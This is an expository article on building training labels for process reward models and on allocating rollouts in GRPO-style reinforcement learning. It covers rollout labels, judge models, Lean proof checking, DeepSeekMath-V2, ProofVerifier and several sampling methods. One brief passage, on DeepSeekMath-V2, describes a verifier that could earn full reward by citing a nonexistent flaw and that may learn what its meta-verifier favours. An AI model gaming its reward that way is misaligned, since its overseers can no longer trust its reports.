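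The search works only if a solution, once wrong, stays wrong. Luo and colleagues state this assumption as "no false positives or negatives". If 5% of the completer's rollouts from a wrong beginning still reach the right answer, each of the probes after steps 8, 6 and 5 has a 34% chance of sending the search past the error. All three go the right way only 29% of the time. Scanning from the start needs only one probe from a wrong beginning in this example, so it finds the error 66% of the time.

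Scanning also has a weakness, because it probes more correct steps, any of which may fail by chance. If rollouts from correct beginnings succeed 30% of the time, the binary search finds the right step 42% of the time and the scan 45%, averaged over all 16 possible positions of the error. The binary search is therefore slightly less accurate but uses about half the rollouts.

If a model checks its own work and recovers from a wrong beginning in 30% of rollouts, at least one of 8 rollouts succeeds 94% of the time. The search then finds the error in step 5 only about once in 5,000 attempts and places it in the final step 79% of the time.

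OmegaPRM also keeps its rollouts in a tree and starts new searches from them. It favors rollouts that ended in a wrong answer although most others from the same point succeeded. With the same amount of computation, it produced 15 million labelled examples, while probing every step produced 200,000. Binary search explains only about a factor of four of this 75-fold gain, so most of the gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts. All the examples come from 12,000 questions and many share their opening steps, so they contain less new information than the same number of independent examples would.

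The trained process reward model helped a little. Luo and colleagues used it to weight the votes among 64 answers from a Gemini Pro model to each of 500 MATH problems. Accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 67.2% for an unweighted vote and 67.6% when the weights came from a process reward model trained on human labels.

### Rollouts, a judge and people

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team compared three sources of step labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions once with rollouts and once with a 72-billion-parameter judge model. The human labels came from about 264,000 samples in PRM800K, a public OpenAI dataset. They trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on each of the three sets.

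The main test was ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error, if there was one. Its score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. The last column of the table gives results from a different test, in which each model picks the best of eight solutions and only the final answer counts.

| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | ProcessBench average | Best of eight |
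| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Rollout labels gave the best results on school problems and by far the worst on olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on rollout labels accepted only 41% of the fully correct solutions, while the model trained on the judge's labels accepted 97%. This is likely because the completer often failed on hard problems even when it started from correct steps, so its labels trained the model to mark correct steps as errors.

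The best-of-eight test reverses the order, but the scores differ by only one point. A plain majority vote scored 66.2, higher than all three. Rollout labels predict whether the final answer will be right, which is what this test measures. The test gives no credit for detecting a flawed step in a solution that reaches the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the judge and the rollouts agreed on the position of the first error. This left about 40% of the data, and a model trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Agreement can be strong evidence that a label is right, because there are many ways to be wrong and two wrong answers may not match. Suppose rollouts find the right position 50% of the time and the judge 60%, their errors are independent, and each spreads its wrong answers evenly over ten positions.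 They then agree on 32% of solutions, and 94% of those labels are right.

Agreement among the judges in the previous section added little because they shared so many errors. Rollouts and a judge seem to share fewer errors. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 million filtered samples scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above a model trained on the human-labelled data and the 72-billion-parameter judge, which scored 61.2.

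Soft and hard labels did about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. Luo and colleagues had found soft labels better on a small test set, with 70.1% of steps classified correctly after training on soft labels and 63.3% after training on hard ones. One explanation is that the filter removes many of the rescued steps, which are the main weakness of hard labels. After filtering, soft labels still mark correct steps on difficult problems as doubtful.

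### How the completer shapes the errors

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, ran four completers with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on ProcessBench, with 8 rollouts per step. They compared the first step from which no rollout succeeded with the error people had marked. They report a noise ratio of 56.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 51.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

They also had each completer answer every question 16 times from scratch, and called its success rate self-confidence. On questions with low self-confidence, the labels tended to place the error too early, because the completer failed even from correct steps. The Qwen model's labels placed the error too late mostly on questions that were easy for it, where it could recover from a mistake. The Llama model's late placements were spread more evenly.

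The solution Ding and colleagues propose is to judge a step's success rate relative to the question's:

$$\text{corrected label} = \min\!\left(\frac{c/N}{\text{self-confidence}},\ 1\right)$$

Two successes in eight rollouts give a corrected label of 1 if the completer solves the question 25% of the time from scratch, because the step has not lowered its success rate. If the completer normally solves the question 75% of the time, the label is 0.33. The method applies these corrected labels only to steps close to the apparent error, and selects questions with high self-confidence.

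The cleaning reduced the noise ratio to 19.1% for the Llama model and 29.4% for the Qwen model. A process reward model trained on 197,000 cleaned samples scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 for training on human labels. Extra rollouts helped when they were used to measure question difficulty. With the training set fixed at 30,000 samples, estimating self-confidence from 128 answers gave better results than estimating it from 64.

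The method treats solutions with correct answers as positive examples without checking their steps. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't detect errors in these solutions.

A stronger completer doesn't solve the problem either. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) compared hard labels from seven Qwen2.5 models with the human labels in PRM800K. Accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, and the largest model, at 32 billion parameters, was less accurate (63.1%) than a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model (65.5%).

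Xie and colleagues trace many of the false positives to reflection, where the completer corrects the earlier mistake. They use a judge model to check whether each successful rollout explicitly revises the step in question, and count those that do as failures for that step. For the 7-billion-parameter general model, this raised label accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2% with a judge of the same size and to 71.0% with a judge twice as large.

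This kind of correction lowers the chance that a wrong step passes, but that chance still grows with the number of rollouts. If the judge catches 80% of the rescues in the earlier example, the rescue rate falls from 5% to 1%. The chance that a wrong step passes then falls from 34% to 8% with 8 rollouts, but it is still 47% with 64.

Removing reflective rollouts raised the trained process reward model's score on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3. Xie and colleagues then retrained the model several times, replacing each label that differed strongly from the model's own prediction with that prediction, which raised the score to 57.4. They justify using the model's predictions as labels by arguing that, after the first correction, a strong disagreement is more likely to come from a bad label than from a bad prediction.

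### What a single success is worth

A step gets the same hard label whether one of its 16 rollouts succeeds or all 16 do. Suppose 10% of steps are wrong, and the completer succeeds in 5% of rollouts from wrong steps and 30% of rollouts from correct ones. By Bayes' rule, a step with exactly one success in 16 has a 64% chance of being wrong, while a step with exactly five has a chance below 0.1%.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, published in February, studied the effect of such steps on training. Their dataset has 565,000 solutions to problems with images, comprising 3.17 million steps with 16 rollouts each. They model a bad label as a random flip with probability $\eta$. If $q$ is the probability that a step is correct, the average squared size of the update from that step is proportional to

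$$(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q) + \eta$$

Without flips, updates are largest for steps where $q$ is near one half, which are the hardest to judge. At $\eta = 0.25$, the first term is zero and the size of the update no longer depends on $q$.

To test this, Li and colleagues trained process reward models on three different quarters of the data. Solutions that mixed correct and incorrect steps gave the best model, followed by those with the lowest success rates and then a random quarter. The first two sets had similar shares of steps labelled wrong (11.0% and 12.6%), but the average success rate was 72% in the mixed set and 60% in the low-scoring one. This fits the idea that positive labels with few successes do harm, although Li and colleagues measured the trained models and not the labels directly.

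They then ranked solutions higher if their steps were split more evenly between the two labels and their positive steps had higher success rates. A model trained on the top 10% performed as well as one trained on the whole dataset. This selection reduces training compute but not the number of rollouts, because the ranking requires rollout results for every solution.

Zhang and colleagues tried every threshold for a positive label from 1/8 to 7/8 and found that results got worse as the threshold rose. A higher threshold relabels doubtful steps as wrong, and on hard problems many of them are correct. Dropping these steps is probably safer than giving them either label, at least when solutions are plentiful.

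### Labels from a proof assistant

If rollouts measure the wrong thing, a better source may be worth more than additional rollouts. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, published in October, take step labels from Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs mechanically. The procedure has three parts:

1. A Claude model writes a proof in ordinary language and pairs each step with a formal version. It gets no feedback from Lean, so its genuine mistakes stay in.
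2. Lean checks the formal steps in order. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and everything after it count as wrong.
3. A second model call decides whether the failure is a mathematical error or only a problem with the formal version. It may repair the syntax once.

This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,000 labelled steps and no human annotation. Lean checks steps exactly, so the labels have no sampling error. They can still be wrong, because a correct step may be translated into Lean incorrectly.

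A blind audit with Claude Opus 5 as the judge shows how often that happens. Before the final filtering, the judge disputed the label on only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but it found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed all failures classed as problems of formalization. In each of the two largest classes that remained, the judge still considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. The judge belongs to the same family as the models that wrote the proofs, so it may also have missed some errors.

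Despite this noise, the labels produced a good verifier. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 500 updates on either the Lean labels or PRM800K's human labels.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Human labels | Lean labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeanPRM-Bench (200 held-out proofs) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
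| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

LeanPRM-Bench was made by the same procedure as the training data, so the other four rows are better evidence. Human labels gave the best result on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. When choosing among 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, the verifier trained on Lean labels picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the one trained on human labels and 32.4% for a random choice.

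The experiment doesn't compare Lean with rollouts directly. Proofs have no final answer to check, so the usual rollout method doesn't apply to them. Developers who label proofs without a proof assistant have to rely on people or on repeated checks by a model. Part of the advantage over PRM800K may come from training on proofs instead of short solutions. Training on the same proofs with a judge's labels would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the proofs, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

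## Reports from large labelling pipelines

DeepSeek-AI first paid mathematicians to label written proofs and then used its own model for the labelling. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model writes proofs and a verifier scores them. The verifier gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one.

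### How DeepSeekMath-V2 labels a proof

The verifier learned from proofs that experts had scored, and its reward depended on how close its score came to theirs. It could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and citing a flaw that didn't exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's written analyses too, and used these grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether a reported flaw is real and justifies the score.

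With the meta-verifier's grade as part of the reward, the average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. (The meta-verifier itself gave those grades, so some of the rise may only mean that the verifier learned what the meta-verifier likes.)

The automatic labelling works as follows:

1. Draw $n$ independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, draw $m$ meta-checks. The analysis is valid if most of them confirm its findings.
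3. Look at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least $k$ of them are valid, label the proof with that score.
4. If no analysis found a flaw that survived the meta-checks, label the proof 1.
5. Otherwise, discard the proof or send it to an expert.

This procedure replaced human annotation entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues don't give $n$, $m$ or $k$, or the share of proofs that ended in step 5. They describe the quality check in one sentence, reporting that the labels "aligned well with expert judgments" without giving a sample size or agreement rate.

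### Why the procedure doesn't take a vote

Suppose a proof has a real flaw and a single analysis finds it 30% of the time. Eight independent analyses find it at least once with probability $1 - 0.7^8 = 94\%$, but a majority of the eight would reject the proof only 6% of the time. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast on graded olympiad proofs. Rejecting a proof whenever any check found an error worked better with more checks, while majority voting hardly improved.

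But false alarms accumulate in the same way. If one analysis reports a nonexistent flaw in 10% of correct proofs, eight analyses will report at least one in 57% of them. The meta-checks are meant to remove these false alarms.

For an illustration, take eight analyses and five meta-checks per reported flaw, let each meta-check be right 80% of the time, and require two valid analyses. If all errors are independent, the outcomes are:

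| Outcome | Flawed proof | Correct proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled flawed | 71% | 0.1% |
| Discarded or sent to an expert | 22% | 4.4% |
| Labelled correct | 7% | 95.5% |

How much a pipeline needs the second check depends on the verifier. Huang and colleagues read cases in which a model had rejected a proof that the benchmark's annotators considered correct. For the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. For GPT-5, only 2 of 20 objections were nonsense, and 9 identified a critical error that the annotators had missed. Agreement with human labels is therefore an imperfect measure of a strong verifier.

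### When all the analyses miss the same flaw

The 94% figure holds only if each analysis is as likely to catch a flaw that earlier ones missed as any other flaw. If some flaws are hard for the verifier to detect every time, repetition helps much less. The next table keeps the average detection rate at 30% but lets it vary between proofs, following a beta distribution as in the earlier example of a judge's verdicts. The last column applies when half of all proofs are flawed and every correct proof passes.

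| Correlation between misses | Flaw found by 8 analyses | Flaw found by 64 analyses | Flawed share of proofs that pass 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 94% | over 99.9% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 98% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 78% | 29% |

Step 5 doesn't help with these proofs. Experts see a proof only if at least one analysis found a problem, so a proof whose flaw every analysis misses enters the training data with a label of 1. Training then rewards the next verifier for overlooking the flaw.

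Shao and colleagues offer some evidence that passing many checks is a sign of a correct proof. On competition problems, their finished model searched until a proof passed all 64 analyses or it ran out of rounds. Experts then graded the best proofs and found complete solutions to 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. The problems they counted as fully solved had proofs that passed all 64 analyses. But these results cover only a few selected proofs by the final model and don't give the error rate of the training labels.

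Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system from Nvidia in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. The system accepts a proof only if two versions of the Nemotron model each give it full marks eight times. To audit their verifiers, they took 300 proofs from their own search and compared the verifiers' judgments with those of a jury of three models from other companies.

Of the 25 proofs that passed, 23 also got full marks from the jury and one lost a point for a formality. The last got zero because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. A third version of Nemotron had also given that proof full marks eight times, so all 24 judgments were wrong. At the 2026 IMO, the system's verifier and the jury both scored the answers to the same two problems too high, which Moshkov and colleagues attribute to a "shared blind spot" of model-based checking.

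More judgments from the same verifiers probably wouldn't have caught that proof, but changing the verifier can help. One version of Nemotron alone accepted eight flawed proofs, and adding eight judgments from the second version removed six of them. Moshkov and colleagues didn't test eight further judgments from the first version, so some of the improvement may have come from having more judgments rather than a different verifier. The combined rule also rejected 81% of the proofs the jury considered correct, up from 69%.

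Changing the judges' instructions can help too. In *Critical or Compliant?*, a 2025 study of flawed reasoning chains, judges caught 31% of omitted steps with a generic prompt and 79% with one based on a list of error types, at the same rate of false alarms.

### ProofVerifier: five judgments and a human audit

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) filter proofs by agreement between models and then have people check how well the filter worked. Each proof gets five judgments, three from DeepSeek-R1 and one each from GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The pipeline keeps a proof only if all five judgments are "correct" or all five are "incorrect".

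People then audit the data in slices, each containing the proofs from one source of problems, one method of generating proofs and one generating model. The auditors check a growing sample in three rounds, covering about 0.5%, 1% and 2.5% of the slice, and compare the unanimous labels with their own. At least 75% of the labels must match in round one, 80% in round two and 90% in round three, or the whole slice is discarded. This is a kind of race, in which auditors spend little time on bad slices. The early thresholds are loose because the early samples are small.

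Of 30 slices, 18 passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%. That average is probably a little high because it comes from the same samples used to select the slices, another case of the winner's curse. A slice with 27 matches out of 30 would just pass, but its true agreement could be as low as 79% (at 90% confidence).

The audit took less than 100 hours. Yang and colleagues estimate that labelling the whole training set of 20,904 examples by hand would have taken at least 1,200. But only 15,076 of the examples have labels from the five judgments. The others are mostly reference solutions, graded student work and deliberately worthless answers. Labelling the 15,076 by hand would take about 750 hours at the speed they assume, or 1,500 at the speed of their own double-checked annotation, which is at least 7 to 15 times as long as the audit took.

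### What unanimity is worth

Across all 30 audited slices, including those later rejected, the five judgments were unanimous on 657 of 861 checked proofs (76%). People confirmed 562 of those 657 labels (86%). They confirmed 94% in the accepted slices and 72% in the rejected ones.

GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash were each right about 75% of the time on the project's test set. Five independent judgments of that quality would all agree on only 24% of proofs, but 99.6% of the unanimous labels would be right. The actual judgments were unanimous three times as often, and the unanimous labels were wrong far more often, as one would expect if the five votes carried only as much information as a much smaller number of independent votes. The panel did worst on GPT-5-mini's rewrites of solutions to USA Mathematical Olympiad problems. It unanimously rejected 13 of these proofs, and people agreed with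 only 4 of those rejections.

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, found a similar error rate using three inexpensive judges on 1,000 human-graded olympiad proofs. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three judges passed, even though the judges could consult a reference solution. Among the proofs that a majority of the judges passed, the figure was about one in four. Requiring all three judges to agree identified 78% of the good proofs, while requiring a majority identified 91%.

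### The bias towards easy proofs

Discarding disputed proofs also leaves a set with a larger share of easy ones. Suppose half the proofs are easy, with each judgment right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each judgment right 50% of the time. Five independent judgments would all agree on 77% of the easy proofs but only 6% of the hard ones, so hard proofs would make up about 7% of the remaining set, and their labels would be right only half the time. Loosening the rule would keep more hard proofs, but their labels would be just as unreliable.

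The slice audit can add to this bias. One of ProofVerifier's methods hides key steps of a reference solution and has a model fill them in, which produces errors that are especially hard to notice. Seven of the 11 slices made this way failed the audit, compared with 5 of the other 19. Dropping the failed slices was reasonable given how bad their labels were, but it also removed examples of the subtle errors that a verifier most needs to learn to catch.

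Yang and colleagues avoided the same bias in their test set by keeping the disputed proofs and having people label them. Their largest verifier, with 32 billion parameters, was right 82.4% of the time on this set, up from 72.5% before training and above the two judges' 75%. So training on the filtered labels also improved its judgment of disputed proofs. The 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy on the flawed proofs rose from 44% to 57%, so it still accepted more than two in five of them.

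### Skywork-Reward-V2: millions of pairs that added nothing

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs, most of them written by language models, from public datasets for general-purpose reward models. They kept 26 million.

In the first stage, people labelled a small set with the help of search engines and other models. Groups of language models labelled a larger set by voting, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples in the prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on the models' labels and tested it on the human ones. They then added up to eight new pairs similar to each pair the reward model misjudged, and one similar to each pair it got right with 90% confidence. After eight rounds, they had just under a million pairs. The second stage used no human annotators. The researchers kept existing labels that agreed with the trained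 reward models and had language models relabel many of the others.

In an experiment on an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set barely improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs kept improving it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 1.8% of the curated mixture, about 290,000 pairs, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

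The second result comes from a less controlled comparison than the first, because the earlier model came from another team and differed in more than its data. A fairer test would be to train the same model on 290,000 uncurated pairs. The result also doesn't mean that 290,000 pairs are enough, since scores continued to rise with more curated data.

Another experiment isolates the effect of the label source, though only for the first round. Filtering new pairs with human labels raised the reward model's average score by 2.3 points, while filtering them with votes from several language models raised it by only 0.1, which may be noise. This fits the audits of judge models, where voting did little to reduce errors that the judges shared.

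But human labels weren't automatically better. In a separate test, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had guidelines for each pair, and 3.2 when they could also use search engines and other models. Looking something up or running the code gives the annotator new evidence, unlike another vote from the same judge.

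Liu and colleagues also report how often each method matched their human labels. On objective questions, language models alone matched 75% of the time, people without tools 81%, and models guided by human-labelled examples 93%. But these labels came from people who used language models as tools, which probably favors the last method.

Discarding pairs also wasted some information. When Liu and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in the 14 million rejected pairs and added those that then agreed with human preferences, the best model's average rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

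### The missing comparisons

None of the three reports includes a second full run that divides the same sampling budget differently. DeepSeekMath-V2 could have used one analysis per proof on many more proofs. ProofVerifier could have used one judgment per proof on five times as many proofs, or kept every majority label, and trained the same verifier on the result. Without such runs, nobody can tell whether the strict labels produced better verifiers than labels that took fewer samples each would have.

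ProofVerifier's own ablations point towards breadth. With a single method of generating proofs instead of several, the 8-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy dropped from 76.8% to 69.9% after the same number of updates. But this also cut the dataset to a third of its size, and the labelling rule stayed the same throughout. Liu and colleagues call an ablation of their whole pipeline infeasible, because each round depends on the last and the annotation takes so long. (The project took about nine months.)

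Matched comparisons are easier when no training is involved. Moshkov and colleagues compared two ways to use about 1.6 billion tokens in the first round of their proof search. With 256 attempts per problem from one version of the model, the top-ranked proofs received a total jury score of 139, only slightly more than the 135 from 128 attempts. With 128 attempts from that version and 64 from another, the score was 159.

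## Training experiments with checkable answers

Researchers have run the matched comparisons that the labelling pipelines lack, but mostly on tasks where a program can check the final answer. These runs need no annotators or judges, so it is practical to train the same model several times, splitting the same number of rollouts differently each time.

An exact checker scores every response 0 or 1, so all correct responses tie and there is no single best one to identify. GRPO trains the model on the contrast between correct and wrong responses to the same prompt, so the purpose of the sampling budget is instead to produce groups that contain both.

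### The chance of a mixed group

Let $p$ be the probability that one response to a prompt is correct, and let the trainer sample $k$ responses independently. All of them are correct with probability $p^k$, and all of them are wrong with probability $(1-p)^k$. In both cases every advantage is zero and the group gives no update. The group is mixed with probability

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

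| Success rate | $k=4$ | $k=8$ | $k=16$ | $k=32$ | $k=64$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% or 99% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 28% | 47% |
| 5% or 95% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 81% | 96% |
| 20% or 80% | 59% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A group of 8 responses is almost always mixed when the success rate is 50%, but only about a third of the time when it is 5%. The formula is symmetric, so a prompt the model nearly always solves wastes as many groups as one it nearly always fails.

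Small groups yield more mixed groups from the same budget. At a success rate of 5%, 64 rollouts spread over eight prompts yield 2.7 mixed groups on average, while 64 rollouts on one prompt yield at most one. But small groups aren't necessarily the best use of a budget, because a mixed group of 8 at this success rate usually contains only one correct response, and a trainer with a few thousand prompts will eventually run out of new ones.

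### Dynamic sampling and its cost

The simplest remedy is to discard any group of responses that all got the same reward. DAPO, a version of GRPO that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with a method called dynamic sampling. According to *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the trainer discards every prompt that produces such a group and samples further prompts until the batch is full.

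If a share $m$ of the groups is mixed, filling the batch takes $1/m$ times as many rollouts as it would if every group were mixed. With groups of 8 and a 5% success rate on every prompt, $1/m$ is about 3.

*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time oversampling adds to each training step for a 14-billion-parameter model. The paper's version of DAPO always samples three times as many prompts as it needs, which raised rollouts per step from 8,192 to 24,576. Generating them took 280 seconds instead of 106, and the whole step took 1.83 times as long as with plain GRPO.

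In six of eight combinations of model and group size, DAPO, which uses dynamic sampling, needed 1.2 to 2.6 times as many rollouts as GRPO to reach the same accuracy. In the other two, it never reached that accuracy. A version that stops sampling as soon as the batch is full would need fewer rollouts early in training, when many groups contain both right and wrong answers.

### VIP: predicting which prompts need more samples

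Dynamic sampling pays for a full group before finding out that it is useless. VIP, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, tries to predict this before generating anything:

1. Turn the text of each prompt into a vector, so that similar prompts lie close together.
2. Predict the model's current success rate on each prompt in the batch from recent results on that prompt and on similar ones. The predictor is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between nearby points.
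3. Choose the group sizes that minimize the total noise in the update, within a fixed budget and with a minimum and maximum size per prompt.
4. Generate the responses, train on them, and use the results to revise the predictions.

Step 3 needs a formula for the noise. For RLOO, a variant of GRPO that compares each reward with the average of the other responses' rewards, a prompt with success rate $p$ and $n$ responses contributes a variance of

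$$\frac{4\sigma^2\,p(1-p)}{n-1}$$

where $\sigma^2$ describes how much the size of the gradient varies between responses. (The gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the model's parameters.) Each further response reduces the noise by less than the one before, which makes this a convex problem with a single solution that a computer finds quickly. Between the minimum and the maximum, $n-1$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If two prompts with success rates of 50% and 5% share 32 rollouts, they get 22 and 10.

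A prompt that the model never solves contributes no noise under this formula, because its groups produce no update. VIP therefore gives it the minimum number of samples. The formula accounts for how noisy an update is, but not for how much the model would learn from a rare success.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with an average of 8 or 16 rollouts per prompt. The baselines were RLOO and Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, adding VIP improved 60 of 72 reported scores and lowered 9. In one of the largest gains, adding VIP to RLOO raised the smallest model's average accuracy on the 2024 problems from 3.4% to 9.7%.

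These gains are hard to separate from chance differences between runs. For the 7-billion-parameter model under plain RLOO, doubling the budget lowered the share of the 2024 problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 53% to 37%. Extra rollouts are unlikely to cause a drop that large, so a gap of ten points between two runs may be due to chance.

VIP also helped a 3-billion-parameter model learn to use a search tool. On the Bamboogle benchmark, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 20% to 23.2% with Dr. GRPO and from 10.4% to 17.6% with RLOO. In an ablation on the AIME problems, replacing the Gaussian process with a simpler predictor hurt performance less than replacing the allocation rule, at least as measured by the share of problems solved in 32 attempts. Prediction and allocation added at most 1.12% to training time.

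### HORA: a pilot sample, then reallocation

In *Where to Spend Rollouts*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure success rates instead of predicting them. Their method, HORA, runs 8 pilot rollouts on every prompt in the batch and then allocates the rest of the budget, which averages 24 rollouts per prompt.

The calculation starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $c$ correct answers in 8 pilot rollouts, the expected success rate is $(c+1)/10$. HORA then assigns the remaining rollouts one at a time, each to the prompt where it is most likely to be the first correct one since the pilot. Wang and colleagues prove that this rule maximizes the expected number of prompts with at least one further success.

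For a prompt with no successes in the pilot, the probability that extra rollout number $\ell+1$ is the first correct one is

$$\frac{9}{(9+\ell)(10+\ell)}$$

For a prompt with no correct pilots, the chance that the next extra rollout is the first extra one to succeed starts at only 10% but falls slowly. For a prompt with 8 correct pilots, it starts at 90% and drops to 8% and then 1.4%, because the first extra rollout has probably already succeeded. If three prompts had 0, 4 and 8 correct pilots and 72 rollouts remained, HORA would give them 57, 11 and 4.

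HORA sets the whole allocation before any of these rollouts run, so they can all run in one batch. The few that go to the third prompt are useful only if they produce a wrong answer, because the model learns nothing from a ninth correct one.

Wang and colleagues compared HORA with GRPO by training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for 200 steps, with 60 prompts per step and 32 responses per prompt. Average accuracy hardly changed for the two smaller models. For the largest model, it rose from 70.8% to 73.9% on the MATH500 benchmark and from 49.8% to 53.9% on AMC23, a set of competition problems.

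The more consistent gain was in Pass@K, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $K$ attempts. With $K$ at 256 or 1,024, HORA beat GRPO in 10 of 12 comparisons and tied in one. GRPO can make a model more accurate on average while narrowing the range of problems it can solve at all. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 94.2% of MATH500 within 256 attempts. It solved 93.4% after GRPO and 94.4% after HORA.

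The larger differences come from very small tests. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 66.7% to 73.3% there by solving 22 instead of 20. The biggest gain in the paper, 13.3 points for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, amounts to four more problems solved.

With the 3-billion-parameter model, HORA's second round of generation increased the time to generate a batch from 19 to 31 seconds and made the whole step 6.9% longer. With the largest model, there was no measurable slowdown. However, HORA's code skips uniform groups during the update and the GRPO code it was compared with doesn't, so GRPO would be somewhat faster with the same shortcut.

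The pilot seems to make a separate predictor unnecessary. Wang and colleagues replaced the uniform starting assumption with five learned ones, including VIP's Gaussian process, and none did consistently better.

### AdaRoll-GRPO: choosing the next prompt after every result

*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) takes adaptation further with AdaRoll-GRPO, a method that selects after each rollout which prompt in the batch gets the next one. It tracks each prompt's successes and failures and starts from the same uniform assumption as HORA.

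The best choice depends on what later rollouts may bring, so the method works backwards. It first gives a value to every possible final set of results. Then it steps back one rollout at a time and computes the value of sampling prompt $j$ as

$$\hat p_j \times (\text{value after a success}) + (1-\hat p_j) \times (\text{value after a failure})$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the current estimate of that prompt's success rate. The best choice in each situation goes into a table, and training only has to look it up.

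Moradi Kalarde and colleagues tried six definitions of value and settled on the smallest reward variance of any prompt in the batch. This favours prompts whose answers have all been the same so far. In their illustration, four prompts share 16 rollouts. Two prompts already have mixed answers after two rollouts each and get no more, so the other two get 5 and 7.

The chosen definition treats all-correct and all-wrong groups alike. In the allocations examined, many prompts that the model always solved got well over the average number of rollouts, leaving fewer for prompts with mixed results.

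They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, logic and commonsense questions, with an average of 8 rollouts per prompt. The baselines were GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO's loss function. Accuracy rose in all 42 comparisons. The average gain over plain GRPO was 4.2 points, with a range of 0.15 to 11.2. Gains tended to be larger on datasets with a wider spread of difficulty. The researchers chose the definition of value based on its results on the same test sets, so the winner's curse probably inflates these figures a little. Most of the other definitions also beat GRPO in most cases.

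Looking up a choice takes almost no time, but the table grows very fast with the number of prompts and rollouts. In one of the experiments, each processor handled 4 prompts and 16 rollouts, which gives about 735,000 possible combinations of successes and failures. With 8 prompts and 32 rollouts, there are over 2 trillion, and treating the prompts as interchangeable would still leave more than 100 million.

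Each choice also has to wait for the previous result, the same drawback that one-at-a-time sampling has on graphics processors. The claim of no added overhead applies only to making the choices and excludes this wait.

### What to do with prompts that have only failed

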